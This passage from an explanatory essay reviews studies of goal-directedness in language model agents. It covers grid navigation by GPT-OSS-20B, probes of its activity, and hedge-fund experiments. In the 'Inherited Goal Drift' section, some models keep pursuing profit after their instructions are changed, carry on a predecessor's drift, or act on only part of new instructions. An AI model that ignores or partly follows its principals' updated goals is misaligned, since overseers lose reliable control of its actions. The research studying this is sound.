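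Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the maximum score. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks that involved measuring blocks, dividing them into two equal towers, and building despite random disturbances, but this order differed from their ranking by success. GPT-4o, for instance, carried out building instructions almost perfectly in isolation, but no better than the others as part of a larger task. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement the models fell short of the maximum score.

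The score does not mistake a model's lack of ability for indifference to the goal. However, it assumes that the model can see how the smaller tasks fit together, and it measures only pursuit of the goal in the instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short, an aim that would compete with careful measuring. Like maximum entropy goal-directedness, the score cannot show how a system chooses.

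### A key that opens nothing

Arghal and colleagues combined tests of behaviour with probes. They had OpenAI's openly available model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square in grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly affect how well the model did. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 trials.

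The experimenters then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of trials, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. Because the key was useless for the task, this resembles a failed devaluation test, although the model had not first learned in these trials that keys were useful. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress during training, since keys usually help players advance in games.

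A probe could reconstruct a blurred map of the grid from the model's activity before the model began its written reasoning. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed map. This suggests that the model sometimes pursued the goal correctly from a mistaken picture of its surroundings. However, some of these matches must be accidental, since there are only four possible moves, and the model's moves overall fitted the real grid better than the map. Another probe, applied after the reasoning, predicted the next move correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Applied before the reasoning, it predicted the next five moves correctly only 7 per cent of the time, though guessing would give 0.1 per cent.

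These results show what a probe can read from the model's activity, but not that the model uses it. When Arghal and colleagues replaced activity in a single layer at the places they had probed, the model's choices did not change. Changing all layers at once did have an effect at some other places.

In October 2026, several of the same researchers studied the same model in a grid with a key and a door (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *The belief-action gap in language model agents*). They gave it one grid together with the start of the reasoning it had written for a different one, then made it choose a move. The model gave a probability of 60 to 67 per cent to the move that reasoning had originally led to, and 13 to 17 per cent to the move it had originally made in the grid it was shown. Adding a single sentence stating that the second-best move was correct also changed the model's choice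 in most cases. This worked every time when the probability of the move it would otherwise have made was still below 70 per cent, and 62.5 per cent of the time when that probability had reached 95 per cent.

Editing the activity was much less effective. The experimenters chose a place in the model where the activity predicted how decided the model was, and added a pattern associated with a particular move. The model switched to that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as with a random pattern. Replacing all the activity there with activity from another decision worked in at most 20.8 per cent of cases. Okcu and colleagues stress that other edits might work better.

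The evidence therefore best supports the view that the written reasoning carries this agent's plan. The agent could still count as having a plan, because the model takes its own text as input before producing each new token, which makes the text part of the mechanism. But the text records that mechanism incompletely. The model's preferred move usually settled about halfway through the reasoning, typically hundreds of tokens before a decision appeared in the text. In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, the model gave the correct answer, when queried separately, that the way was blocked.

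### When the instructions change

In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), agents managed an imaginary hedge fund and had to choose between maximising profit and minimising emissions, which required different stocks. In one experiment, the instructions at the start of the conversation were to maximise profit. After 15 steps, the experimenters rewrote them to prioritise low emissions, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Claude that reasons before acting usually switched.

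When a model keeps pursuing its old goal, the reason is as unclear as it is with an overtrained rat. The model may not have registered the new instructions, or may have registered them without using them. Other experiments separated these cases better. When models were told in advance that the goal would change at a certain point, most of the newer ones recognised the change, but some then acted on only part of it. For example, after taking over from a weaker model, several put new money into profitable stocks but kept the low-emission stocks already in the fund, although the instructions required them to use the whole budget.

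Of the tested models, only the older GPT-4o-mini failed to keep to the profit goal for 30 steps when messages urged the models to consider the environment. When other models took over a fund from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the goal in the instructions. GPT-5.1 was the only model that resisted drift consistently across the fund experiments.

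### Playing a part

On one view, all these results arise because a next-token predictor lowers its training error by continuing texts as their writers would. Many texts are about people who want something, so predicting those texts well requires keeping track of what the people want. When the instructions describe a fund manager who maximises profit, the network writes what such a manager would plausibly do next. On this view, the goal belongs to the character and not to the network, as the ambition in *Macbeth* belongs to Macbeth and not to the actor. Everitt and colleagues themselves accept that language models may not be best understood as agents.

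Several findings fit this view well. The models that took over a drifting fund continued the story they were given, and GPT-OSS-20B followed reasoning written for another grid. The tendency to go for useless keys also makes sense if the network is continuing something that looks like a game, because people pick up keys in games.

Playing a role can still require the skills of the character. A language model playing a programmer can write a program that runs, while an actor in the same role only has to look convincing. To continue a strong chess player's game, a network has to find strong moves somehow, whether the goal of winning belongs to the network or the character. The rhyme experiments are therefore evidence of planning even if the poet is only a character. The role-play view is about whose goal it is, and it leaves open whether the network searches, plans or looks up a response.

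Further training also complicates the comparison. Developers train language models to be helpful and honest, for instance, so the finished models do more than predict existing text. When GPT-5.1 took over a fund, it did not simply continue the pattern it was given. A defender of the role-play view can answer that a reliable assistant is also a role, and that training has made it the usual one. This reply is fair, but it makes the view harder to test, because the view then fits both a model that keeps to its goal and one that drifts from it.

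The view can still be tested by changing the character the network plays. A goal that belongs to the character should disappear with it, whereas a goal that belongs to the network should appear whichever character it plays. The failure to switch from profit to emissions does not settle this, because the network could still imitate the old transcript. A better test would start a new transcript for each of many different characters and look for a goal that none of their descriptions mentions. If GPT-OSS-20B went after useless keys as a postman, a gardener and a chess player, the tendency would belong to the network, though we would still have to find out whether it was more than a habit.
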